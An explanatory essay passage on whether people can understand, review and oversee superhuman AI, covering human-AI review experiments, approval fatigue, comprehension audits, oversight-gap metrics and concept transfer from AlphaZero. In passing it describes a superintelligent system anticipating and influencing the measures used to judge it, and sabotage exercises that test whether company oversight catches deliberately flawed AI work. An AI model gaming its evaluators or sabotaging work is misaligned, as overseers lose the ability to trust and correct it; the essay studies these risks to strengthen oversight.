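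When an AI system has no track record, people need to examine its reasoning, and Rost distinguishes two ways this can fail. The reasoning may be opaque, meaning people lack the tools or access to see it, or incomprehensible, meaning human minds could not follow it even with full access. Progress in interpretability research could fix opacity but not incomprehensibility.

His example of opacity is COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. COMPAS is a simple statistical model, and one study found that it predicted no better than untrained volunteers with a little information. Defendants couldn't examine its reasoning because its developer claimed trade secret protection. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult it but required written warnings about its limitations. The obstacle was legal and the court did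 not remove it, so even curable opacity may remain.

By contrast, Rost expects a superintelligent system to be incomprehensible. He argues that its advantage would come from performing mental operations that people cannot, and that it would lose this advantage if it had to reason in ways people could follow. This is the weakest step in his argument, because a system could also outperform people by being faster, remembering more or combining fields that no one person has mastered, and somebody might still be able to follow each step. People can also sometimes understand an answer that they lacked the ability to find. Rost acknowledges that if the real obstacle turns out to be opacity, the problem he treats as deep becomes an engineering one.

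The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy made a more general case for pessimism in 2019. He argued that advanced AI systems will be unable to explain some of their decisions accurately, and that people will be unable to understand some of the accurate explanations. A complete account of what a huge neural network did would be too long for anyone to take in. A short account has to leave something out, but so does every useful explanation. A doctor who explains a prescription skips most of the chemistry, and her patient is usually no worse off. An incomplete explanation does harm when it omits something that would have changed the listener's decision, and Yampolskiy's argument doesn't show how often that would happen.

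### Authority that people cannot follow

Even perfectly calibrated trust would not settle whether a superhuman system should make decisions for people. David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that knowing better is enough to give someone the right to be in charge. Rost builds on Estlund's point and on John Rawls's idea of public reason, under which political power is legitimate only if those who hold it can justify it with reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. Citizens can't accept or reject reasons they are unable to assess. A 200-page court ruling passes the test because a diligent reader could work through it, but a ruling that nobody could understand would fail.

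In the philosopher Joseph Raz's alternative account of legitimacy, an authority is legitimate if following its directions helps people do what they already have good reason to do, and they can judge this by its record without understanding its reasoning. Rost considers this the most promising defense of AI authority, but he thinks it weakens as the capability gap between people and AI grows, partly because the system could anticipate and influence the measures people use to judge it. The system might also become the only one able to tell whether those measures still reflect what people care about.

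People can hold an authority to account even when they know less than it does. A central bank, for example, publishes minutes, its officials answer questions from legislators, and politicians can replace its leaders. If the minutes are unhelpful, the other two checks still work. Rost argues that for a superintelligent authority these checks would fail together, because they all depend on overseers who can judge the authority's performance for themselves.

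One might object that Rost guarantees his result by applying tests from democratic theory to a system that he defines as beyond human understanding. He replies that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions, so they don't reject everything. Central banks, for example, do fairly well on accountability, while algorithmic sentencing partly fails on legitimacy. But someone who thinks good results are enough to justify authority still has no reason to accept the tests. To answer that person, Rost has to rely on his point about measurement, which is that people need some independent way to tell that the results are good.

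On the human side of alignment, what people need to understand about an AI system depends on the role they give it. The Wisconsin court let COMPAS inform a sentence but not determine it. A judge can keep to that distinction as long as she can form her own view of the case. If she no longer can, the system may in effect decide the sentence, even though no one chose to give it that role.

### Recording what people do not grasp

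In August 2026, Barrett and colleagues proposed a practical way to deal with gaps in understanding. Their proposal concerns safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They worry that companies under time pressure, using AI to help write the documents, can now produce a convincing safety case that nobody involved really understands.

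They would have the decision-maker write a statement about her own understanding. For each part of the case, she says whether she could explain and defend it herself or is relying on someone else, and she justifies any such reliance. She also keeps a register of what she does not grasp. Each entry records how well she understands the item (not at all, only its role, partially or fully) and whether her decision depends on understanding it. The first row below is a general illustration from Barrett and colleagues, and the others come from the RobotCorp exercise, in which a team member played the decision-maker.

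| Item | How far she grasps it | Does the decision depend on grasping it? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a particular test works internally | Its role only | No, only on the test's result | Record it and go on |
| How well the oversight controls perform | Its role only | Yes | Resolve it, justify relying on others, or do not decide |
| Updates during use, and how fast people would detect problems | Its role only | Yes | The same |
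| A weakness in the argument about the agent's awareness of its situation | Partially | Yes | The same |

The register replaces the question "Do people understand this system?" with a list of smaller questions, most of which have answers. The register allows for harmless gaps in understanding, but in the RobotCorp exercise all three gaps in the decision-maker's understanding of the safety argument concerned points on which her decision depended. The team had already scaled the decision back from deploying the agent to investing in better controls and evidence.

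People can overestimate how well they understand an AI system, so Barrett and colleagues include tests in their proposal. In one, an expert changes one fact about the system, and the decision-maker predicts the consequences in writing before she sees the answer. In the other, a different expert plants an error in the safety case for her to find. Barrett and colleagues have not yet given these tests to anyone, so it is unknown whether they measure real understanding.

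The exercise also showed that deference has limits. A chief executive may rely on a technology chief, who relies on a head of research, who relies on safety engineers. Barrett and colleagues leave open how the executive could show that the whole chain deserves her trust. For one of RobotCorp's controls, there was no established practice and so no body of experts to defer to, a situation that could become common with superhuman AI.

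### Which kinds of understanding the human side needs

Everyone who relies on an AI system needs to know roughly how competent it is in each domain, because calibrated trust consists mostly of that knowledge. They do not need to follow the system's reasoning. When a task has prompt and public results, people can judge a system's competence even if it is far better at the task than they are.

Someone also needs to understand the system's aims, and here a track record is much weaker evidence. Two systems with different aims can produce the same results as long as those aims lead to the same actions. Not every user has to investigate a system's aims, just as not every patient has to investigate medical schools, but Hardwig's chain has to end with people or methods that can. A doctor can do without knowing the system's inner workings, which matter mostly because specialists may have no better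 way to check its aims.

Whether people need to understand the reasons for a particular output depends on the decision. They don't need to when they will soon find out whether the system was right and can tolerate a mistake. They do when neither is true, or when they want to object to the reasoning itself, as citizens may when a system exercises authority over them.

The second premise is therefore false for calibrated trust in a system's competence and true for criticizing its reasoning. Whether it holds for trust in the system's aims is unsettled, and depends on whether specialists can find evidence about those aims other than the system's good behavior.

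## Does human review still help when the AI is the stronger party?

Human review improves a stronger AI system's answers only if the reviewer corrects more errors than she introduces. This gets harder as the AI improves, because there are fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to spoil. In experiments where the AI was better than the people working with it, the people made its results worse on average. Reviewers also face more output than they can read, which may be the more urgent problem.

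### A small model of review

Suppose an AI system answers correctly with probability *a*, and a person reviews every answer. She wrongly overrides a share *f* of its right answers and corrects a share *h* of its wrong ones. Their joint accuracy is

*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*h*.

The first term counts the right answers that survive her review, and the second counts the wrong answers she corrects. Joint accuracy is higher than *a* only if

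*h*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*).

The right-hand side is the odds that the AI is right. Suppose that *f* is 0.05 and *h* is 0.30, so the reviewer is six times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. If the AI is right 70 percent of the time, this ratio only has to exceed about 2.3, and her review raises accuracy from 0.70 to 0.755. If the AI is right 95 percent of the time, the ratio has to exceed 19, and her review lowers accuracy from 0.95 to 0.9175. In 1,000 answers from the better system, she corrects 15 of the 50 wrong ones but spoils about 48 of the 950 right ones. Her skill is the same in both cases, but with these values of *f* and *h*, review lowers accuracy once the AI is right more than about 86 percent of the time.

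In practice, *f* and *h* will change as the AI improves. The remaining errors are probably harder for people to spot, which lowers *h*. The reviewer may also learn to override the AI less often, but this tends to lower both *f* and *h*. To raise the ratio, she has to get better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but they rarely do equal harm. With the 95 percent system, the reviewer spoils about 3.2 answers for each one she corrects. Leaving aside the time it takes, her review is still worthwhile if each error she catches would have done, on average, more than 3.2 times as much harm as each error she introduces. A radiologist who orders some unnecessary second scans but catches a missed tumor easily passes this test. She might fail it if her wrong overrides led doctors to stop treatments that were working.

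### Experiments on people working with AI

Many studies compare people who have AI assistance with people who don't. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, for example, found that physicians with AI assistance had the right diagnosis among their top three in about 75 percent of consultations, compared with 62 percent without it. That is a good reason to give physicians the AI. To learn whether physicians improve on the AI's diagnoses, researchers have to compare the pair with the AI working alone.

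*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviews 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI did better than people alone, with a Hedges' g of 0.64 (roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations). But they did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

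That second average combines two opposite results. People and the AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the experiments resemble the model fairly closely.

One study that Vaccaro and colleagues describe shows how much depends on the reviewer. It used the same interface for several tasks, with AI that was 73 percent accurate. At detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent alone and 69 percent with the AI, which was below the AI's score. At identifying birds, people scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with the AI. For review to improve on a 73 percent accurate AI, *h*/*f* has to exceed 2.7, so the ratio must have been above 2.7 for the birds and below it for the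 hotel reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves.

Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI, and there were signs that the losses might be fading. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken separately, showed no overall effect in either direction. But the losses reappeared when Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find papers and extract the numbers. By October 2026 they had 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 of the effect sizes came from experiments that also measured the AI alone, and in those, people with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). Excluding 8 outliers among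 the 54 experiments reduced the loss to g = −0.20.

Trials with doctors fit this pattern. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes one from 2024 in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76 percent for those with access to a language model and 74 percent for those without, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested having the AI give either the first opinion or the second. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), both arrangements improved on conventional resources, but the trial did not show that doctors and AI together were better than the AI alone.

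A study of skin disease gives enough detail to fill in the model. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer multiple-choice questions, look at an AI system's answer and its cited sources, and then keep or change their own answer. Over 736 decisions, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The reported counts imply that the AI was right in 644 of those decisions, or 87.5 percent. The physicians ended up wrong in 67 of the 644 cases where the AI was right (*f* ≈ 0.10) and right in 31 of the 92 where it was wrong (*h* ≈ 0.34). The ratio *h*/*f* was therefore about 3.2, but it had to exceed 7 for the physicians' review to improve on the AI's answers. The AI made the physicians about 12 points more accurate, but their final answers were still about 5 points less accurate than the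 AI's.

The AI in that study was an open-weight model that a clinic could run on its own computers, and it was well behind the best systems of 2026. The questions also had a known answer and a fixed list of options. Real patients leave things out, change their minds and refuse treatments, and doctors may help most where there is no answer key to measure their contribution. The experiments are therefore good evidence about whether review catches wrong answers, but much weaker evidence about the rest of a doctor's work.

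### Trusting the AI too much and too little

Reviewers fall short of the required ratio either by relying on the AI too much and accepting its wrong answers, which lowers *h*, or by relying on it too little and rejecting its right answers, which raises *f*.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a case of over-reliance. Researchers gave 27 radiologists mammograms along with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 ratings were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the rating was wrong, the share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly fell from 80 to 20 percent among the inexperienced and from 82 to 46 percent among the very experienced. Even the experts made many errors that they would probably have avoided without the ratings. A good system would be wrong far less than 30 percent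 of the time, so the experiment shows how people respond to a wrong suggestion, not how often real products mislead them.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a more reassuring result from a trial of an AI system. There were only 32 readings out of 5,264 (0.6 percent) in which pathologists became less accurate after seeing the AI's answer. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of the readings, so the pathologists had few chances to be misled. Review would make such a system more accurate only if pathologists were more than about 43 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to overturn a right one.

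Reviewers can lose the benefit of a good AI system by relying on it too little. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports that the Harvard researcher Pranav Rajpurkar described a study in which an AI model outperformed 78 percent of 227 radiologists at reading chest X-rays. Giving the radiologists its results did not improve their average accuracy, because they gave the AI too little weight. Rajpurkar proposed dividing the cases instead. The AI would read the cases where its confidence was high, and clinicians would read the rest and see its advice only when they were unsure.

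Other evidence favors dividing the work over having a person check all of it. In the 2026 meta-analysis, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this comparison cannot establish cause. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), which draws on a wider set of studies, similarly finds that where the AI is already stronger, people have repeatedly made results worse unless someone designed the collaboration carefully. It also cites an experiment in which consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer on a task just outside the AI's abilities. Dividing the work therefore requires someone to know where those abilities end. An AI that is better on average may still be worse on an identifiable group of cases, which people can usefully take, but if no such group exists, dividing the work by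 accuracy assigns all of it to the AI.

### When explanations help

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an AI's explanations improve human reviewers' decisions only to the extent that they let reviewers verify the AI's answers. An account of how the AI reached an answer is usually not enough.

Their example is a maze. An AI says that a path leads from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person has to trust the AI or solve the maze herself. If the AI also highlights the path, she can trace it with her finger in a few seconds and find out whether it runs through a wall. She doesn't need to know how the AI searched for it. (If the AI says there is no path, highlighting cannot help her, because one blocked route does not rule out all the others.)

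Fok and Weld sorted 29 published comparisons by whether the explanation allowed this kind of checking. In 24 it did not, and many of these explanations marked the words or facts that had most influenced the AI. In 21 of the 24, people working with the AI did no better than the stronger of the two alone. In the other 3 they did better, but they also did so when shown only the AI's answer and its confidence. In the 5 comparisons where the explanation allowed checking, people and AI together outperformed either one alone. This pattern is suggestive, but there were only five such comparisons, and Fok and Weld already knew the studies' results when they classified them.

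Chanda and colleagues' study suggests that citations, which look like explanations people can check, may also make an AI's wrong answers more convincing. When the AI was right, physicians who had started out wrong switched to its answer 77 percent of the time if they judged that a citation supported it and 34 percent if they did not. But when the AI was wrong, physicians who had started out right kept their answers in only 8 of 23 cases where a citation seemed to support the AI, compared with 23 of 25 where none did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not vary the citations experimentally. Still, a passage about the right disease can seem to confirm an answer that it does not establish, so an explanation that only looks checkable may be worse than none.

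Fok and Weld's argument implies that people can still usefully review a superhuman system's answers when they are hard to find but easy to check. It offers little support for reviewing predictions such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, because nothing the AI could highlight would let a reviewer verify the prediction when it is made.

### More output than anyone can read

The model assumes that the reviewer examines every answer. If she has time for only a tenth of them, her review can provide only a tenth of the benefit, and if she hurries through all of them, *h* will probably fall. People who review the work of AI agents routinely have too little time to check every answer carefully.

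*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, August 2026) argues that the way developers design agents makes people worse at overseeing them. A user has to pursue her own goal while supervising the agent. The agent asks for permission so often that she starts approving requests without reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. It also produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than she can follow. Because she does less of the work herself, her skills and her sense of what is going on fade, so she is least prepared to step in when it matters most. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation. Developers may worsen the problem by training new agents on the approvals of people who had stopped paying attention.

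Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build in pauses at important decisions and add displays that help people catch up on what the agent has done. They want employers to rotate overseers, teach them to recognize fatigue and keep them in practice at the underlying work. Their argument relies heavily on research into older automation and on developers' accounts of their own experience. This evidence makes the decline plausible but does not measure how fast it happens with agents.

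*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) argues that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts cannot understand. The paper is about AI companies. At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, AI now writes at least 75 percent of new code. The paper quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

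One analysis of code review covered public AI projects from 224 organizations on GitHub, where developers share code and review each other's changes. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183 percent. For changes with no detectable AI use, the share formally reviewed by another person stayed at about 80 percent. But reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell to 46 percent of their early-2024 rate, and for changes with detectable AI use they fell to 36 percent. Reviewers were still approving changes but apparently looking less closely at each line. Cleaner code, or automatic tools that catch small problems first, could also explain part of the fall, and open-source projects may differ from companies' private ones.

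*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the oversight gap and offers a way to track it. The gap is the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. More automation could widen the gap by producing more work to check, raising the stakes of each decision and leaving researchers with less hands-on knowledge. It could also narrow the gap, because agents leave detailed logs, AI tools can help with monitoring, and researchers who no longer write code have more time to review it, if they choose to.

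Nobody can state the gap as a single number, so Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures. For the most direct one, companies would randomly sample AI-generated work and record what kind of human review each item received, what defects were found, how serious they were and how long they took to find. A rising defect rate would suggest a widening gap. But this measure counts only the defects that someone finds, so a company whose reviewers stopped looking might seem to be improving. Another measure partly corrects for this. Testers instruct an AI to sabotage work in a closed environment and count how often the company's oversight catches it. Because the testers know what sabotage they ordered, they can estimate something close to *h*.

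### What an approval is worth

Bodkin and colleagues call approval of AI-written work "meaningless" if the person approving it does not understand it. The model supports this in one sense. If a reviewer approves everything, *f* and *h* are both zero, and accuracy stays at *a*.

Lumbroso (2026) gives another reason in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*. Someone can pass a yes-or-no checkpoint without understanding anything, so a list of approvals looks the same whether or not anyone thought about them. He would require a record of what would have reversed each important choice. For example, an agent that kept the newer of two versions of a file might record that the older one still referred to a deleted part of the program, which another person could check.

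"Meaningless" is too strong for some cases, because a person can have good grounds for approving work she doesn't follow, such as test results or a long record of success. Lumbroso describes having AI systems build an entire mobile app without reading its code himself. He tested whether the app did each thing he had specified and sent back what was wrong, including text too small to read at a glance. His approval was real evidence about whether the app served its purpose, but very little evidence about how it worked inside. This is one person's account of his own project, with no comparison. The approach also depends on users being able to see the faults, and they might not see a fault in how a company trains its next AI model.

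### How comprehension audits would work

For work of that kind, Bodkin and colleagues propose to test whether the people responsible for it understand it. A comprehension audit would go as follows:

1. Auditors, ideally from outside the company, learn its systems and follow its research, watching for signs that people have stopped reading AI output.
2. They select a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, at random or because something looks wrong. Hundreds of agents may have contributed, but the people who directed the work and accepted the results answer for all of it.
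3. They study the code, results and records without telling the team, and then call a meeting at short notice so that nobody has time to cram.
4. At the meeting, which resembles a thesis defense and might last 90 minutes, the team explains what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display material but not to answer questions.
5. The auditors grade the work as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. To pass, at least one team member must have understood each important aspect when the team approved the work.
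6. After a failure, the company pauses every release that depends on the work until the team has closed the gap. The team can appeal. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything.

The company would not discipline individuals for failing, because fear would encourage them to hide what they don't know.

Sampling makes this practical. If a share *p* of a company's work would fail an audit, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. When a quarter of the work would fail, 17 audits find a failure with 99 percent probability. When 5 percent would fail, it takes 90. These numbers hardly depend on how much work the company produces, so audits can detect a general loss of understanding even if AI output grows tenfold. Random audits are poor at finding isolated cases, however. If one piece of work in a thousand would fail, even a 90 percent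 chance of finding one takes about 2,300 audits.

No company has tried this yet. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a three-month pilot of at least 22 audits, which would take auditors about 1,000 hours and the company's staff about 150. They acknowledge that if the pilot found few gaps, it could not show whether the staff understood their work well or the audits were bad at finding ignorance.

### Can audits replace understanding by each user?

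Institutions could do much of the work of assessing AI for its users, just as regulators inspect drug factories for patients, most of whom don't know how the inspections work. A hospital could measure *a*, *f* and *h* for each type of scan and each group of doctors, then tell doctors which of the AI's readings to review. If the hospital eventually learned which readings were right, it would have better evidence than any one doctor could collect.

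A comprehension audit checks whether the builders understand what they built. It does not establish whether a particular X-ray reading is correct or whether a doctor's patients resemble those in the training data. In the earlier X-ray example, the doctor noticed a problem with portable scans that an auditor visiting the developer would probably have missed, because it showed up only in use. Institutions depend on reports like hers, so even if most users understand little, some must be able to recognize a problem.

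Audits also need experts who can understand the work. Bodkin and colleagues do not ask teams to explain a neural network's behavior beyond what is usual in the industry, because nobody could pass such an audit today. This is reasonable, but it sets a precedent. If AI began to make design decisions that no expert could explain, companies could use the same argument to exempt those decisions, and competition would give them a reason to do so. An auditor who refused the exemption would have to fail the work. The team would then have to learn what it had missed, which it could do only if people were capable of understanding it.

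## Can people learn what a superhuman system knows?

People can learn some of what a superhuman system knows, including things no person knew before. The objection's third premise, that people cannot follow what superhuman systems do, is therefore false of at least some systems that are superhuman in the narrow sense. The best evidence comes from chess, Go and mathematics. But most of the learners were leading experts, and the chess and Go players remained well behind the programs even after learning from them.

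### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to chess champions

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. It combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched the network for ideas that people lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025, first released in 2023). Extracting an idea from a machine and teaching it to people is called concept transfer.

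Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge. They assume that the network represents each concept as a direction among its activations, the numbers it computes internally when it processes a position. To find concepts that AlphaZero learned late in training, they picked positions where two strong versions of the program disagreed about the best move. For each position they recorded the continuation that AlphaZero chose and several that it rejected. They then solved for a vector *v*, with as few nonzero entries as possible, such that at every step *t*

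*v* · *z*ₜ(chosen) ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ(rejected),

where *z*ₜ stands for the activations after *t* moves. The vector picks out something that the chosen plan has more of than the rejected ones all the way along. For plans that work by preventing something, the inequality is reversed.

This produced many candidates, but a lot of them were familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them in two stages.

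1. **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the finished program's move in positions involving the concept. They trained this "student" on some of those positions and tested it on others. If the concept was useful, the student improved more than one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.
2. **Novelty.** They tried to rebuild each remaining vector from patterns in the network's activations, using positions from human games and then positions from AlphaZero's own games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the more accurate reconstruction. This removed another 27.1 percent, leaving fewer than 18 of every 1,000 candidates.

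Each grandmaster then studied three or four concepts without being told what they were. The study had three stages, with about four puzzles per concept at each stage. The grandmasters first solved puzzles unaided, then saw AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
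| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25 percent to 47 percent. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the center. AlphaZero moved it farther up the board, where a Black pawn could chase it away, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This seemingly wasteful detour draws the pawn forward, which weakens the defenses around Black's king. White can then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still come out better. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the teaching and two of four afterward.

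A strong player can follow this plan once she has seen it, but the concept is harder to define. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it is not clear exactly what its puzzles have in common. The grandmaster seems to have learned to use an idea that nobody has put into words.

Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept because it had only four participants and few puzzles. They also say the grandmasters may have learned to expect strange moves in general. A comparison group of grandmasters who studied unrelated positions from AlphaZero's games could have tested this, but the study made that comparison only for its AI students. Chess is also easier to teach than most subjects, because AlphaZero's moves provide an answer key and playing out the position shows why a plan works.

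Other AI systems may organize their knowledge in ways that are harder for people to learn. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays chess at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the center with up to 85 percent accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 percent in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength.

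### What Go players learned

Professional Go players have been learning from superhuman programs outside the laboratory since AlphaGo, another DeepMind program, beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analyzes more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, taken from the first 60 moves of each game. KataGo, a superhuman program, rated each move by comparing the player's chance of winning after it with the chance after the program's own best move.

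The quality of play changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. Players also began to leave known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before the superhuman programs, new moves were on average about 0.6 points worse on the quality index than familiar ones. Afterward, familiar moves improved by about 0.6 points and new ones by about 1.1, which nearly closed the gap.

Some of this improvement could have come from memorizing the programs' moves, so Shin and colleagues looked at situations where memory would not help. About 60 percent of the professionals' moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved too. Moves made right after an opponent departed from the program's recommendations also improved. By move 21, 99 percent of games had reached a sequence nobody had played before, but play also improved between moves 21 and 50. The professionals had apparently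 learned something general enough to use in new positions.

A rise after 2016 does not prove that the programs caused it, but *Computers and chess masters* describes stronger evidence from a natural experiment. Go players serving in the Korean Army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while players with access did. In another study it describes, the quality of play stayed fairly level until a free program came out in early 2017, and younger players then gained more than older ones. This timing suggests that players learned more from trying out moves on a program than from watching AlphaGo's games.

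In the second of those studies, the improvement leveled off at about two percentage points in less than two years. Professionals had learned some of what they could from the programs, but the programs remained far stronger, and the professionals were not on course to catch up.

### Using the model as a teacher

A Go program gives moves and winning chances, and players have to work out the reasons. A language model can discuss its answers. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers use this ability to help people understand the models themselves. In agentic interpretability, a model "proactively assists human understanding" over a conversation. It tracks what the person knows and where she is confused, and adapts its explanations so that she can form a better mental model of how it works. In most other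 interpretability research, researchers examine a model's internal workings without its cooperation.

The proposal closely matches the human side of bidirectional alignment and cites Shen and colleagues' review. Kim and colleagues value people's understanding because it helps people avoid falling further behind AI, not only because it helps fix models.

In one hypothetical example, a version of AlphaZero can talk. It might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slower positional play, and give her puzzles slightly harder than she could solve alone. Researchers would test whether she had learned a concept by asking her to predict where it applied in new positions and comparing her answers with the program's. If the program could not supply those answers, they could check whether her chess rating rose.

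Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this method gives up completeness in exchange for interaction. A conversation can easily miss important behavior, so they consider the method less suitable for high-stakes safety work, especially if the model might be deceptive. Even a cooperative model may be unable to explain itself. They compare it to a native speaker who can't state the rules of her language's grammar.

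The method is also hard to evaluate, because every conversation is different and depends partly on the person's replies. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models as stand-ins for students during development. This would be cheap, but an AI student may easily learn something that confuses a person. Schut and colleagues' teachability filter has the same weakness, so their test with grandmasters was important. The talking AlphaZero is hypothetical, and the proposal reports no experiment with learners.

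### New words for machine concepts

A model that explains itself in ordinary language has to use words that people invented for their own ideas. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that people and machines need new words for concepts they do not share. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) tests a way to create such words.

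Researchers added an invented word to a small language model's vocabulary and left the rest of the model unchanged. They then trained only the numbers that represent the word, using requests such as "Give me a ___ answer" paired with answers of a particular kind. They did this with seven words for simple ideas such as brevity, flattery and wrong answers. On average, using the words moved the model's answers 92 percent of the way from its usual answers to the training examples.

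The model could also describe many of the invented words, although nobody had trained it on descriptions. Its description of the word that produced wrong answers mentioned incomplete or meaningless replies that were "like a digital shrug". Hewitt and colleagues tested these descriptions by substituting them for the invented words. The longer descriptions reproduced 83 percent of the difference on average, compared with 39 percent for the best single-word synonyms.

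Such a description can mislead people. For example, the model suggested "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced one-sentence answers. When the researchers asked it for "a lack answer", its average answer fell from about 43 sentences to 16. The same request cut a larger Google model's median from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym because the models respond to it consistently, in a way no person would guess.

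A description can therefore pass this test if it controls the model, even if a person learns nothing useful from it. Most of the invented words also stood for ideas people already had. The experiments show that new words can convey concepts to a model and sometimes get a readable description back, but not that people can learn a superhuman concept this way.

### Explaining the Jacobian counterexample

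Mathematicians have had to learn from AI without a teacher or a set of puzzles. On July 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebraic geometry. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* reports that he found it using Anthropic's language model Fable 5.

The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks space near each point. If the determinant is a nonzero constant, nearby inputs never share an output, so the map can be undone near any point. The conjecture held that such a map can always be undone over all its inputs at once.

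The counterexample works in three dimensions. With *u* = 1 + *xy*, it sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to the three numbers

*u*³*z* + *y*²*u*(4 + 3*xy*),

*y* + 3*xu*²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*),

2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*.

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is a map whose Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere. But it sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so nobody can tell from the output which point it came from. A student can check this with arithmetic and some algebra. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz also confirmed it with a proof-checking program on the day of the announcement (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026).

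The check proves that the conjecture is false but does little to explain why. The mathematician Terence Tao addressed that question on July 21 in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). The determinant of a map like this one could have 1,299 nonconstant terms, and all of them must vanish. That imposes far more conditions than there are coefficients to adjust, so the formula looks like "a massive miracle". Others had already found a geometric explanation, but Tao wanted one that used less advanced mathematics and left fewer coincidences unexplained.

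His explanation begins with multiplying a linear polynomial *L* by a quadratic polynomial *Q* to get a cubic. A typical cubic has three roots, and any one of them could have come from *L*, with the other two from *Q*. Three different pairs therefore give the same cubic (once a rule fixes how to scale *L* and *Q*), so multiplication cannot be undone as a whole. It can still be undone locally if *L* and *Q* share no root, because a slight change in the cubic moves its roots only slightly, and it is still clear which one belongs to *L*.

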